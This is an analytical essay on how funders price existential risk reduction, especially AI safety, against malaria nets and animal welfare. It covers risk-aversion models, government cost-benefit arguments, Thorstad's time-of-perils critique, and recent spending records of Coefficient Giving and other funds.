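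Her results imply that removing one basis point of risk for $1 billion saves about 120 healthy years per $1,000, because eight billion people living for another 150 years adds up to 1.2 trillion years. The next table applies this conversion to the prices from the previous section.

| Source of the figure | Cost per basis point | Basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 | Compared with malaria nets |
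|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's median for AI safety research | $26.7 million | 37 | 4,500 | 235 times as good |
| Zhang's willingness to pay | $100 million | 10 | 1,200 | 63 times |
| SoGive's standard | $1 billion | 1 | 120 | 6 times |
| Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound | $10 billion | 0.1 | 12 | 0.6 times |
| Cotra's floor, for pandemic research | $20 billion | 0.05 | 6 | 0.3 times |

Projects are as cost-effective as the nets at about $6.3 billion per basis point removed. The first two figures are more optimistic than any scenario Duffy considered plausible. She rejected her three most generous scenarios, in which $1 billion removes at least 55 basis points in expectation, as outside the range that even optimistic researchers propose.

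Her model favours existential risk work more than a test that counts only people already alive, because most of the 150 years belong to people who don't exist yet. If only people alive today count, and they have 40 healthy years left on average, the existential risk figures fall by almost three-quarters. Scenario 7 is then about 12 times as good as the nets, not 44, scenario 4 is under three times as good, and the break-even price drops to about $1.7 billion per basis point. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that, if only existing people count, the same investment is worth less in ten years' time, because some of them will have died and the people who replace them hardly count.

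Diminishing returns could also reverse the comparison. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guessed that the last dollars donors spend on existential risk over the coming decades will do 10 to 100 times less good than the first $1 billion. That would cut scenario 7's estimate from 844 healthy years per $1,000 to between 8 and 84. Someone who ignored the far future could then easily prefer malaria nets.

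Funders can also compare AI safety with animal welfare work. Duffy estimated that campaigns against caged-hen eggs achieve the equivalent of 1,132 healthy human years per $1,000 using her organisation's estimates of how much hens can suffer, and 73 using much lower estimates. At the higher figure, the campaigns do more good per dollar than existential risk work in every scenario she considered plausible. A funder who counts animals but not distant generations might have no reason to choose AI safety, even though it compares well with malaria nets.

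A $100 million project has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of making the difference in scenario 7, 1 in 62,500 in scenario 4 and 1 in 670,000 in scenario 1. Scenarios 7 and 4 pass the 1 in 100,000 threshold used earlier. A $1 million grant with the same chance per dollar would fail in all three.

### What risk aversion does to a long shot

Duffy also wrote Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which counts up to 100,000 years of the future but drops the assumption that funders are risk neutral. She begins with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The riskier option saves more lives in expectation (12 against 9.9), but many people would prefer the safer one.

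The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk can represent that preference. For a gamble with two outcomes,

Value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and *r* is a function that shrinks probabilities. If *r* squares them, the safer option is worth 0.99² × 10 ≈ 9.8 lives and the long shot is worth 0.01² × 1,200 = 0.12 lives.

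The effect on a grant depends on what counts as an outcome. The invented grant, for example, has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe whose probability is 10%.

- A funder who wants to **avoid the worst** looks at how the world turns out. The grant raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.900001, and the square of that chance from 0.81 to about 0.8100018. The gain is 1.8 in a million, so the grant is worth nearly twice as much as it would be to a risk-neutral funder.
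- A funder who wants to **make a difference** looks at what the money changes. The one in a million chance shrinks to one in a trillion, and saving 8 billion people is worth only 0.008 lives instead of 8,000.

The second rule penalises long odds, but a mugger can overcome the penalty by raising the stakes. With 500 trillion lives at stake, the grant would again be worth 500 lives. But suppose the grant also has a one in 10 million chance of causing the catastrophe. Under the same rule, that chance of harm counts almost double, while the chance of success counts for a millionth of its size. The grant is then worse than doing nothing, however many lives are at stake, because a larger future makes the harm larger too.

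Squaring probabilities is quite a strong form of risk aversion. A funder that did so would need a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving 10. Duffy found that even a funder that required only a 3% chance should reject every existential risk project she modelled, if it cared about making a difference in this sense.

She also tried a difference-making rule that gives worse outcomes more weight. For example, if losing 10 lives gets twice the weight of saving 10, a 50% chance of each is worth (10 − 20)/3, or about −3.3 lives, instead of zero.

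The last attitude she modelled was ambiguity aversion, which means giving more weight to the worse estimates when it is unclear which estimate is right. Suppose that, on three equally credible estimates, a grant removes 3 units of risk, removes 1 unit, or adds 1 unit. On average, it removes 1 unit. An ambiguity-averse funder that gives the estimates weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 values the grant at only a third of a unit. With enough extra weight on the worst estimate, the value becomes negative.

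The table gives some of Duffy's results. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, each further point means ten times as much, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Scores are best compared within a column. The "risky" projects have larger expected effects than the "safer" ones but are more likely to fail or backfire.

| Project | Risk neutral | Making a difference, moderate | Ambiguity aversion, lower | Ambiguity aversion, higher | Avoiding the worst, moderate |
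|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 |
| Safer, same period | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, effects last 100 to 1,000 years | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Safer, same period | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hen campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moderate aversion to making no difference rules out all four existential risk projects, while aversion to the worst outcomes leaves them at least as good as the nets. Ambiguity aversion separates the safer projects from the risky ones. The twelve scenarios show the same split. Scenarios 7 and 9 are almost equally good on average, but even slight aversion to making no difference turns scenario 9 negative, because 45% of its effects are harmful. Scenario 7 stays positive under small to moderate aversion.

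A funder could reasonably reject these rules. One commenter on Rethink Priorities' work argued that, in economics, risk aversion comes from the declining value of money, because a second million improves a person's life less than the first. Lives saved don't seem to lose value in this way. Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, so a grant that fails Duffy's difference-making test may still be consistent with Open Philanthropy's principles. But the failure shows that the grant depends on accepting a low chance of success.

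### What governments should pay

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the American figures to argue that preventing catastrophes is worthwhile without longtermism. They consider a decade of spending on pandemic defences, nuclear security and AI safety, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They expect it to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

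1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. The lowest value that the Department of Transportation puts on a life is about $7 million, which makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting that sum by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

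About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the case much stronger.

The argument works better for governments than for philanthropists. Worldwide, a reduction of 0.1 points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is cheap for a department that values a life at $7 million, but expensive for a funder that can save one for $5,000. Even with a reduction of 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. The average is also weak evidence about AI safety, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion of spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Nearly all the rest is for pandemics. They expect the best parts of the package to do much better than the average, and AI safety might be one of them.

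The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley say that a full defence of it would not fit in their chapter. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but nobody can check whether the measures would meet it. On their most cautious assumptions, the package is not worth its cost if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

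The size of the underlying risk also matters. Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next century, 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, and spread the total evenly to get 1.85% per decade. Removing 0.1 percentage points then means removing about a twentieth of the risk. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the same reduction would mean removing more than half of it. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that the dangers from AI and pandemics may peak after the coming decade.

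The result also depends on the dollar value placed on a year of healthy life. At $100,000, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite for medical treatments, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold outdated and believe many of the individual measures would pass even at $50,000.

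They don't want governments to adopt the longtermist argument, partly because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in existential risk. For refuges, which would save few people alive now, they suggest asking what citizens would willingly pay out of concern for the future. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

### If the danger never passes

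The far future may matter less than longtermists think, even if nobody excludes it on principle. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who believe existential risk is high should usually value reducing it less.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, that comes to only four centuries, while at 0.1% it is 999. Now suppose a grant removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and the expected value of those that follow. The grant is therefore worth

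*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whatever the starting level, so cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth the same as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating the risk is worth only one century.

The trillions of future lives drop out of this model, but there can still be a case for a grant. The invented AI safety grant removes one part in 100,000 of a 10% risk. If AI were the only danger and the risk stayed at 10% in every century, the grant would be worth 1/100,000 of a century for 8 billion people, or 8 million healthy years, which is 400 times the bar. If other dangers added another 10% per century, it would be worth about half as much. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) argues that correcting three common mistakes, including ignoring these background dangers, substantially lowers the value of such work.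 But Thorstad's earlier paper allows that some efforts might be cost-effective enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

If risk stays high, reducing it does not have astronomical value, even if each century is worth more than the last. At a risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century if value grows linearly and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. At 0.2%, the same proportional cut is worth 50 centuries with linear growth and nearly 50,000 with quadratic growth.

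The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will become very low if people survive the next few centuries. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the enormous value of reducing risk, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

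| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts the main reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would cut the risk by that much. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 this century, and an engineered disease or a hostile AI could follow the settlers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined the Future Fund, argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when pessimists mostly fear new technology. The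 argument also assumes that societies will spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

Thorstad sets aside the argument most relevant to AI funders, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. Others object to the idea that the risk stays constant. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that it should be harder to kill 10^20 people than 10^10, so the risk should fall as humanity grows. Another reader noted that Ord's one-in-six estimate covers only this century, and Thorstad agreed that many people with high estimates expect the danger to pass.

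A longtermist doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose it is 20% per century, with a 1% chance that it drops to 0.01% after two centuries and a 99% chance that it never drops. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries, and 94% of that value comes from the 1% chance. Thorstad has replied that most of the extra value is lost if the risk falls but rises again from time to time. A 1% chance isn't minute, but if a grant wouldn't be worth making without the vast future, and the chance of that future is far below 1%, the case for the grant rests on the kind of long shot that critics describe.

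*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) concludes that it is not in standard population models, even if current and future people count equally. Such arguments can also persuade people who don't object to long odds. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a response to Rethink Priorities' research, expresses a continued preference for risk-neutral expected value, but less certainty than before that it clearly favours existential risk work.

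### When rare simulations decide the result

Rethink Priorities also built a cross-cause model, a program that compares health, animal welfare and existential risk projects. Users enter a range for each uncertain number. The program draws 150,000 combinations of values from these ranges and calculates the result of each, including whether the project fails or backfires. By default it counts only effects within the next 1,000 years and excludes space settlement, but users can extend the future as far as they like.

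With a long future and inputs that the researchers found plausible, existential risk projects had the highest expected value. However, the estimates switched between positive and negative from run to run, and stabilised only after billions of simulations. If a grant has a one in a million chance of making the difference, there is an 86% chance that it never does so in 150,000 simulations. If it causes a catastrophe in one simulation and prevents none, the average is negative. A billion simulations would include about 1,000 successes, enough for a fairly stable average.

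More simulations can't correct the inputs, though. The expected value depended mainly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space, and the researchers had little idea of either. They found that including rapid expansion as a possibility made existential risk work look extremely cost-effective, "practically no matter how unlikely it is", which is close to the mugger's arithmetic. The expected value might instead be massively negative if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would expand fastest. The program can't model that correlation because it draws each input independently.

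Duffy listed her models' focus on one project at a time as a limitation. Rethink Priorities later released a Portfolio Builder, which deals with whole portfolios of giving.

Even with more ordinary projects, the researchers found that much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of inputs. Some results were too rare and extreme to fit on their charts but still contributed a large share of the total. Multiplying uncertain inputs easily produces this pattern. Suppose a project's value is the product of three numbers, each with a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 10. At least two of them are 10 in only 2.8% of cases, but those cases supply 54% of the expected value. Health grants whose value depends on several uncertain steps can have the same pattern, so a grant that relies on a lucky combination is Pascalian only if that combination is also extremely improbable.

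## What the spending records show

A funder has to make choices in its budget that it can leave vague in its policies, because money spent on malaria nets can't also go to AI safety. Each of four decision rules would lead to a different budget.

| Rule | Malaria nets | Asteroids | Longer odds with bigger stakes | If AGI looks nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted expected value, counting a vast future | Almost nothing | Only if it removes risk as cheaply as AI work | Yes, if the stakes grow faster than the odds shrink | More for AI |
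| Expected value for people alive now or soon | Yes, if they save lives more cheaply than the next AI grant | Only if it saves lives as cheaply as nets | No, because the stakes stop at about 8 billion lives | More for AI |
| Small-probability discounting | Yes | No | No | More for AI, in large grants |
| Worldview diversification | Yes, from a separate share | Up to the staff | Up to the staff | Depends on how the worldviews divide the money |

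In the third row, the threshold applies to each grant separately. In the last row, the staff who spend a worldview's share could follow any of the other three rules.

### A billion dollars each for AI and global health

Coefficient Giving's spending by cause since 2015 is hard to reconstruct. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts the total at $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna. A commenter on *Eric Dalva’s Quick takes* said that the funder used to publish an overview of its giving but now features only selected grants. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which adds up grants from several funders' databases, warned that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. An estimate of the AI share based on published grants could therefore be far off.

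The funder's own totals are safer to rely on. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for money committed, which can include payments due in later years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

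According to Berger, total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025 to over $1 billion, so it was probably about $650 million in 2024. By these rough totals, AI's share rose from about a quarter to about a third, and biosecurity's rose from about 5% to 6%. Together they made up around 40% in 2025, whereas in 2018 Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of all available money for longtermist work. The two categories may leave out some longtermist grants, but these figures don't suggest that longtermist work has come to dominate the budget.

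In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to global health programmes that GiveWell recommends, such as vaccination and malaria nets. The following July, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that it would give more than five times as much. The new sum nearly doubles the total it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade, though Coefficient Giving describes the increase as a one-off surge. It also plans to give significantly more to farm animal welfare in 2026, but its announcements don't say how much.

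Coefficient Giving expects to commit about $1 billion to AI safety and $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. This split is hard to reconcile with unrestricted expected value. To spend the extra money, the funder halved its bar for global health from a return of 2,000 to about 1,000, or one year of healthy life for every $100. At 40 healthy years per life, the new bar equals 250 lives per $1 million. The invented AI safety grant saves about 5 million lives in expectation when future people are included, which is 20,000 times as many. Even if that research were 100 times less effective, it would save 200 times as many lives as the new bar requires. A funder that compared the causes on these numbers would fund very weak AI research, or save the money for later, before buying more bednets.

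The budget is also hard to reconcile with a rule that counts only people alive now or soon. At Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point, AI safety saves a life for $125, while the new bar for health grants is $4,000 per life. A funder following this rule would keep moving money from health to AI until the next AI grant cost $3.2 billion per basis point. Coefficient Giving may already have reached that point, since the best projects get funded first, but nobody has measured it.

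The lower bar also makes it easier for AI grants to pass the present-people test. With the tournament superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk of extinction, the hypothetical grant would save 304 lives, which is too few for the old bar of 500 but enough for the new one.

Worldview diversification most easily explains why health and AI each received a billion dollars. But it would explain $300 million for health and $1.7 billion for AI just as easily, because Coefficient Giving has no formula for setting the shares. The funder also reserves the option to change course if it concludes that one worldview "overwhelmingly dominates".

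### Likely and unlikely catastrophes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, offers a clearer comparison between risks because nearly all of its money goes to protecting humanity's future. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the fund's 89 recommended grantees by cause, based on their websites. About $29.4 million of the $34.2 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and only $161,000 to all other catastrophic risks. The remaining $2.1 million went to other areas, including fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

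The next table compares the fund's spending on catastrophic risks with a split proportional to the probabilities that Shulman and Thornley started from.

| Risk | Probability over the next century | Share if money followed probability | Share of the fund's catastrophic risk spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 56% | 92% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 28% | 0.5%, shared with every other remaining risk |
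| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 17% | 8% |

The biggest risk gets the most money, but probability alone can't explain how the money is divided. On these figures, nuclear war is more likely than an engineered pandemic but gets at most a sixteenth as much money. Coefficient Giving also spent five to six times as much on AI as on biosecurity in 2024 and 2025, a higher ratio than that of the two risks' probabilities.

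None of the four rules requires funders to spend more on more probable risks, because a funder should also consider how much risk each dollar removes. Governments already spend heavily on nuclear security, so a small donor may find little to add. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026, pays for nuclear and biosecurity work only where it overlaps with AI. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* attributes this to fewer opportunities in those areas and limited expertise among the fund's staff.

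Every rule in the table is compatible with spending nothing on asteroids, so a funder's neglect of them wouldn't show which rule it follows, even though Ord puts the risk from them at only one in a million this century. Suppose that each doubling of the world's spending on a risk removes the same fraction of it. The best split is then proportional to the size of the risks, and a 10% risk from AI is 100,000 times as large as the risk from asteroids. If the world spent $351 million on AI safety, it should spend about $3,500 on asteroids. Governments already spend far more than that on looking for asteroids, so a funder could ignore them without objecting to small probabilities.

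Funding for projects with far smaller odds than AI safety and far larger claimed stakes would be better evidence of Pascalian reasoning. Neither the Survival and Flourishing Fund's categories nor the Transformative AI Fund's plans include anything like Wilkinson's research into running minds on positronium. The closest is probably work on digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences), which the Transformative AI Fund expects to support with a small minority of its grants. There could one day be vastly more digital minds than people, but many people who take digital sentience seriously don't think its probability is tiny, and the fund's case for supporting this work doesn't depend on a tiny probability.

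The absence of such projects is some evidence against fanaticism in practice. The evidence would be stronger if funders had received serious proposals and turned them down. A fanatic might also fund ordinary AI safety research, thinking that the best way to reach any enormous payoff, however exotic, is to make sure humanity survives the arrival of AGI.

The FTX Future Fund had less time to build a record. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022, about six months after its launch. At that rate it would have given a little over $300 million in its first year, less than a third of its upper target. Benefits to people already alive could have justified one of its larger grants, $10 million to the start-up HelixNano for work on a universal COVID vaccine. So the fund wasn't spending only on remote possibilities, but the total doesn't show how it would have chosen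 between one of those and a vaccine.

### Small grants and the threshold

Grant sizes are better evidence of whether funders ignore small probabilities. If reducing risk has a fixed price, a smaller grant has a smaller chance of making the difference. The table uses Zhang's price. The average grant size for Coefficient Giving comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which counted 226 published AI grants worth about $400 million in total in 2025, using somewhat broader categories than the funder's own.

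| Spending | Amount | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average Long-Term Future Fund grant | $43,000 | 1 in 23 million |
| Coefficient Giving's average published AI grant, 2025 | $1.8 million | about 1 in 560,000 |
| All Long-Term Future Fund grants, 2017–2026 | $35 million | about 1 in 29,000 |
| Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant | $160 million | about 1 in 6,000 |
| Coefficient Giving's expected AI commitments, 2026 | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

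A funder that applied the earlier threshold of one in 100,000 to each grant separately would reject the average grant from either organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant would fail even at $1 million per basis point, the most optimistic price anyone suggested in the discussions. The fund nevertheless made hundreds of such grants. Its managers may not have applied a threshold like this, may have applied it to the fund as a whole, which passes comfortably at Zhang's price, or may have believed that their best grants were far more effective than any of these prices imply.

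Berger describes a grant that illustrates the last possibility. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme run by students connected with Stanford, whose first cohort had five fellows. The programme became MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers at a time and reports that over 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. At Zhang's price, the original grant had a one in 4 million chance of making the difference. Grantmakers who believed that a programme like this might grow so much could reasonably have put the chance much higher. But Berger chose the example because it succeeded, and he says many of the most successful grantees didn't look promising at first.

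Coefficient Giving has since moved towards larger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). A funder that discounted small probabilities grant by grant would welcome this shift, since bigger grants are more likely to pass its threshold. Coefficient Giving says it is making larger grants because it wants to back its strongest grantees generously, and it still makes many small ones.

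### Spending as AGI came to look nearer

In 2022, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the funder's published grants and projected $105 million for 2025. By its own count, the funder committed more than three times that amount in 2025, and it expects to commit almost three times its 2025 total in 2026. The two counts use different categories, but no plausible adjustment for this would make the growth fit the projected line.

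Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking gave two main reasons in 2026. First, many experts had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and the grantmaking head had also come to expect it sooner because of rapid technical progress and AI companies' growing revenue. Second, the funder expected many new donors and wanted organisations to grow in time to use their money well. Coefficient Giving also set up a team to plan for AGI arriving very soon, although it thinks most of its work would be worthwhile even if that doesn't happen.

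Expecting AGI sooner can justify spending much more each year, even if the size of the risk stays the same. Suppose a donor has $3 billion to spend on AI safety before AGI arrives. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year if AGI is 30 years away and $600 million a year if it is five years away. The donor spends six times as much each year without changing its view of the stakes, the probability of catastrophe or the value of a typical grant. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are growing by about the same factor between 2024 and 2026.

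The increase is therefore what we would expect from a funder that takes the forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show whether the funder is thinking only of the 8 billion people alive now or also of the trillions who might live later. If anything, a nearer date strengthens the case based on people alive now, because more of them will still be alive when the danger arrives.

Two details suggest that forecasts weren't the only cause. Biosecurity commitments grew by a factor of 2.2 in 2025, slightly more than the 2.1 for AI. Expecting AGI sooner might explain some of that, since advanced AI could help people design dangerous pathogens, but a richer funder would probably have spent more on both anyway. And much of the extra AI money in 2025 came from the technical safety team, which increased its grants from $46 million to $157 million. Berger explains that more capable AI systems had made useful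 experiments easier, and that the field now lacked funding and talent more than promising lines of research. On this account, the team's grants had become more effective as well as more urgent.

Berger changed his mind about AI. He had doubted that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but in March 2026 he wrote that continued fast progress looked like the default. He still warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because helping start new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding existing ones. Within months, however, the funder was on course to nearly triple its AI giving.

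Other funders moved in the same direction. The Long-Term Future Fund had a broad longtermist remit, but in its last few years it mostly funded work on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to spend more on nuclear risk and on resilience to all kinds of catastrophes. Some resilience work, like the invented refuge, is hard to justify without counting future generations. If funders were mainly trying to secure the largest possible future, their shift away from resilience work would need some other explanation, such as a belief that AI is now a much more urgent danger.

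It is less clear whether funders shifted money from other risks to AI. *Historical EA funding data* found that Open Philanthropy's published spending on AI had risen while its spending on other catastrophic risks had stayed about the same over roughly five years. A reader found this puzzling because the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had "had to massively downsize" and several research centres had shrunk. The figures for other risks covered only Open Philanthropy's grants, so cuts by other funders could explain why these organisations shrank.

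### When several causes move together

AI progress makes AGI look nearer and the donors richer. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. The money expected in future is tied even more closely to AI. Semafor cites an estimate that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and it describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives. A funder could therefore spend more on AI because it fears AGI more, because it has more money, or because it hopes to attract donors from AI companies, and the spending totals alone wouldn't show which.

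Grants from 2022 to 2024 help separate the effect of concern about AI from the effect of funders' wealth. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 convinced many people that AGI was closer, but FTX had just collapsed and Meta's shares had fallen. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* calculated that longtermist grants in its database fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 9% for global health and 23% for animal welfare. If the belief that AGI was closer had been the only influence on spending, longtermist grants should have risen. The comparison is rough because the database leaves out some funders and many unpublished grants, but it suggests that spending can fall for lack of money even while concern about AI grows.

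Spending also depends on the donors' preferences. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* explained that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted, which was one reason to look for other donors. By 2026 Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and Coefficient Giving says it deferred more to that wish when it raised its giving to GiveWell's recommendations. Open Philanthropy had also said that the founders, Tuna and Moskovitz, were becoming more involved, so some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would now reflect their input. A sudden change in the budget may therefore be due to these two donors, whose reasoning doesn't appear in the grant files.

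Staff time also shapes the budget, and Coefficient Giving calls it the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for a new institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation. By contrast, it can give a billion dollars through GiveWell with very little extra work. The apparent balance between AI and global health could partly reflect where money is easier to spend.

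Berger writes that the first AI grants felt highly speculative and that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back the early work. A small AI budget at that time therefore doesn't show that the funder thought AI unimportant or the odds of success too low. Concern for reputation could also keep strange projects out of the spending records. Berger expects that working with more donors will tempt the funder to be more cautious, and he wants it to keep making bets that look weird.

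The GiveWell decision shows that a spending total can reveal little about the reasons behind it, even within one organisation. Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the funder's global health and wellbeing programmes, both arrived at $1 billion, although they disagree about the case for the grants and about when transformative AI will arrive. Berger sees the grants as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification because they are safer and better evidenced than most of the funder's other work. Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness bar already accounts for those advantages.

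The funder's expectations about AI also give it a reason to spend health money sooner. It expects transformative AI, if all goes well, to make the world so much richer that poor countries will need less aid. A belief that AGI is near can therefore raise both budgets, so a stable ratio between them doesn't show that the belief had no effect.

### What would tell the rules apart

Coefficient Giving warns that much of the money it expects depends on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive. If AI companies lost value while the technology kept advancing, the funder's budgets would help show what drives its AI spending. Its view of the danger would seem to be the driver if AI spending held up while other budgets shrank, but wealth would be the simpler explanation if every budget shrank in proportion.

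It would also help to know the funder's minimum standard for AI grants. It publishes a numerical bar for global health, but in 2023 it defined the longtermist bar only by comparison with particular past grants. Suppose staff estimated the cost per basis point of the weakest AI grant they would accept. A figure near $3.2 billion would mean they expected AI and health grants to help people alive today about equally per dollar. A figure of $1 trillion would mean they were paying about $1.25 million for each present life saved in expectation, which only the value they placed on future generations could explain. A figure of $100 million would suggest that something other than a shortage of money, such as staff time or a fixed budget share for each worldview, was limiting AI spending.

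The two expected-value rules would lead funders to respond differently if they changed their minds about the future. If Thorstad's argument convinced staff that existential risk will stay high for many centuries, the expected value of a vast future would mostly disappear. A funder relying on that value should then cut its AI budget sharply, unless benefits to people alive now were enough to justify the spending. A funder that counted only people alive now would have no reason to change its budget.

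The most useful evidence on whether funders discount small probabilities would be a list of rejected applications with the staff's estimates of their odds of success. A funder with a strict probability threshold would reject small projects but accept larger versions of the same work, while a funder that judged projects by the cost of reducing risk would treat the two much the same. Coefficient Giving says it will keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets, but it could reject a proposal because the odds were too low or because nobody had time to investigate it.

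The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports on its grants, broken down by cause, size and assessed impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. The reports should make the fund's choices easier to follow than those of most funders. But they will not show whether the fund has a minimum probability of success, or what it is, unless they also cover projects the fund rejected as too unlikely to succeed.
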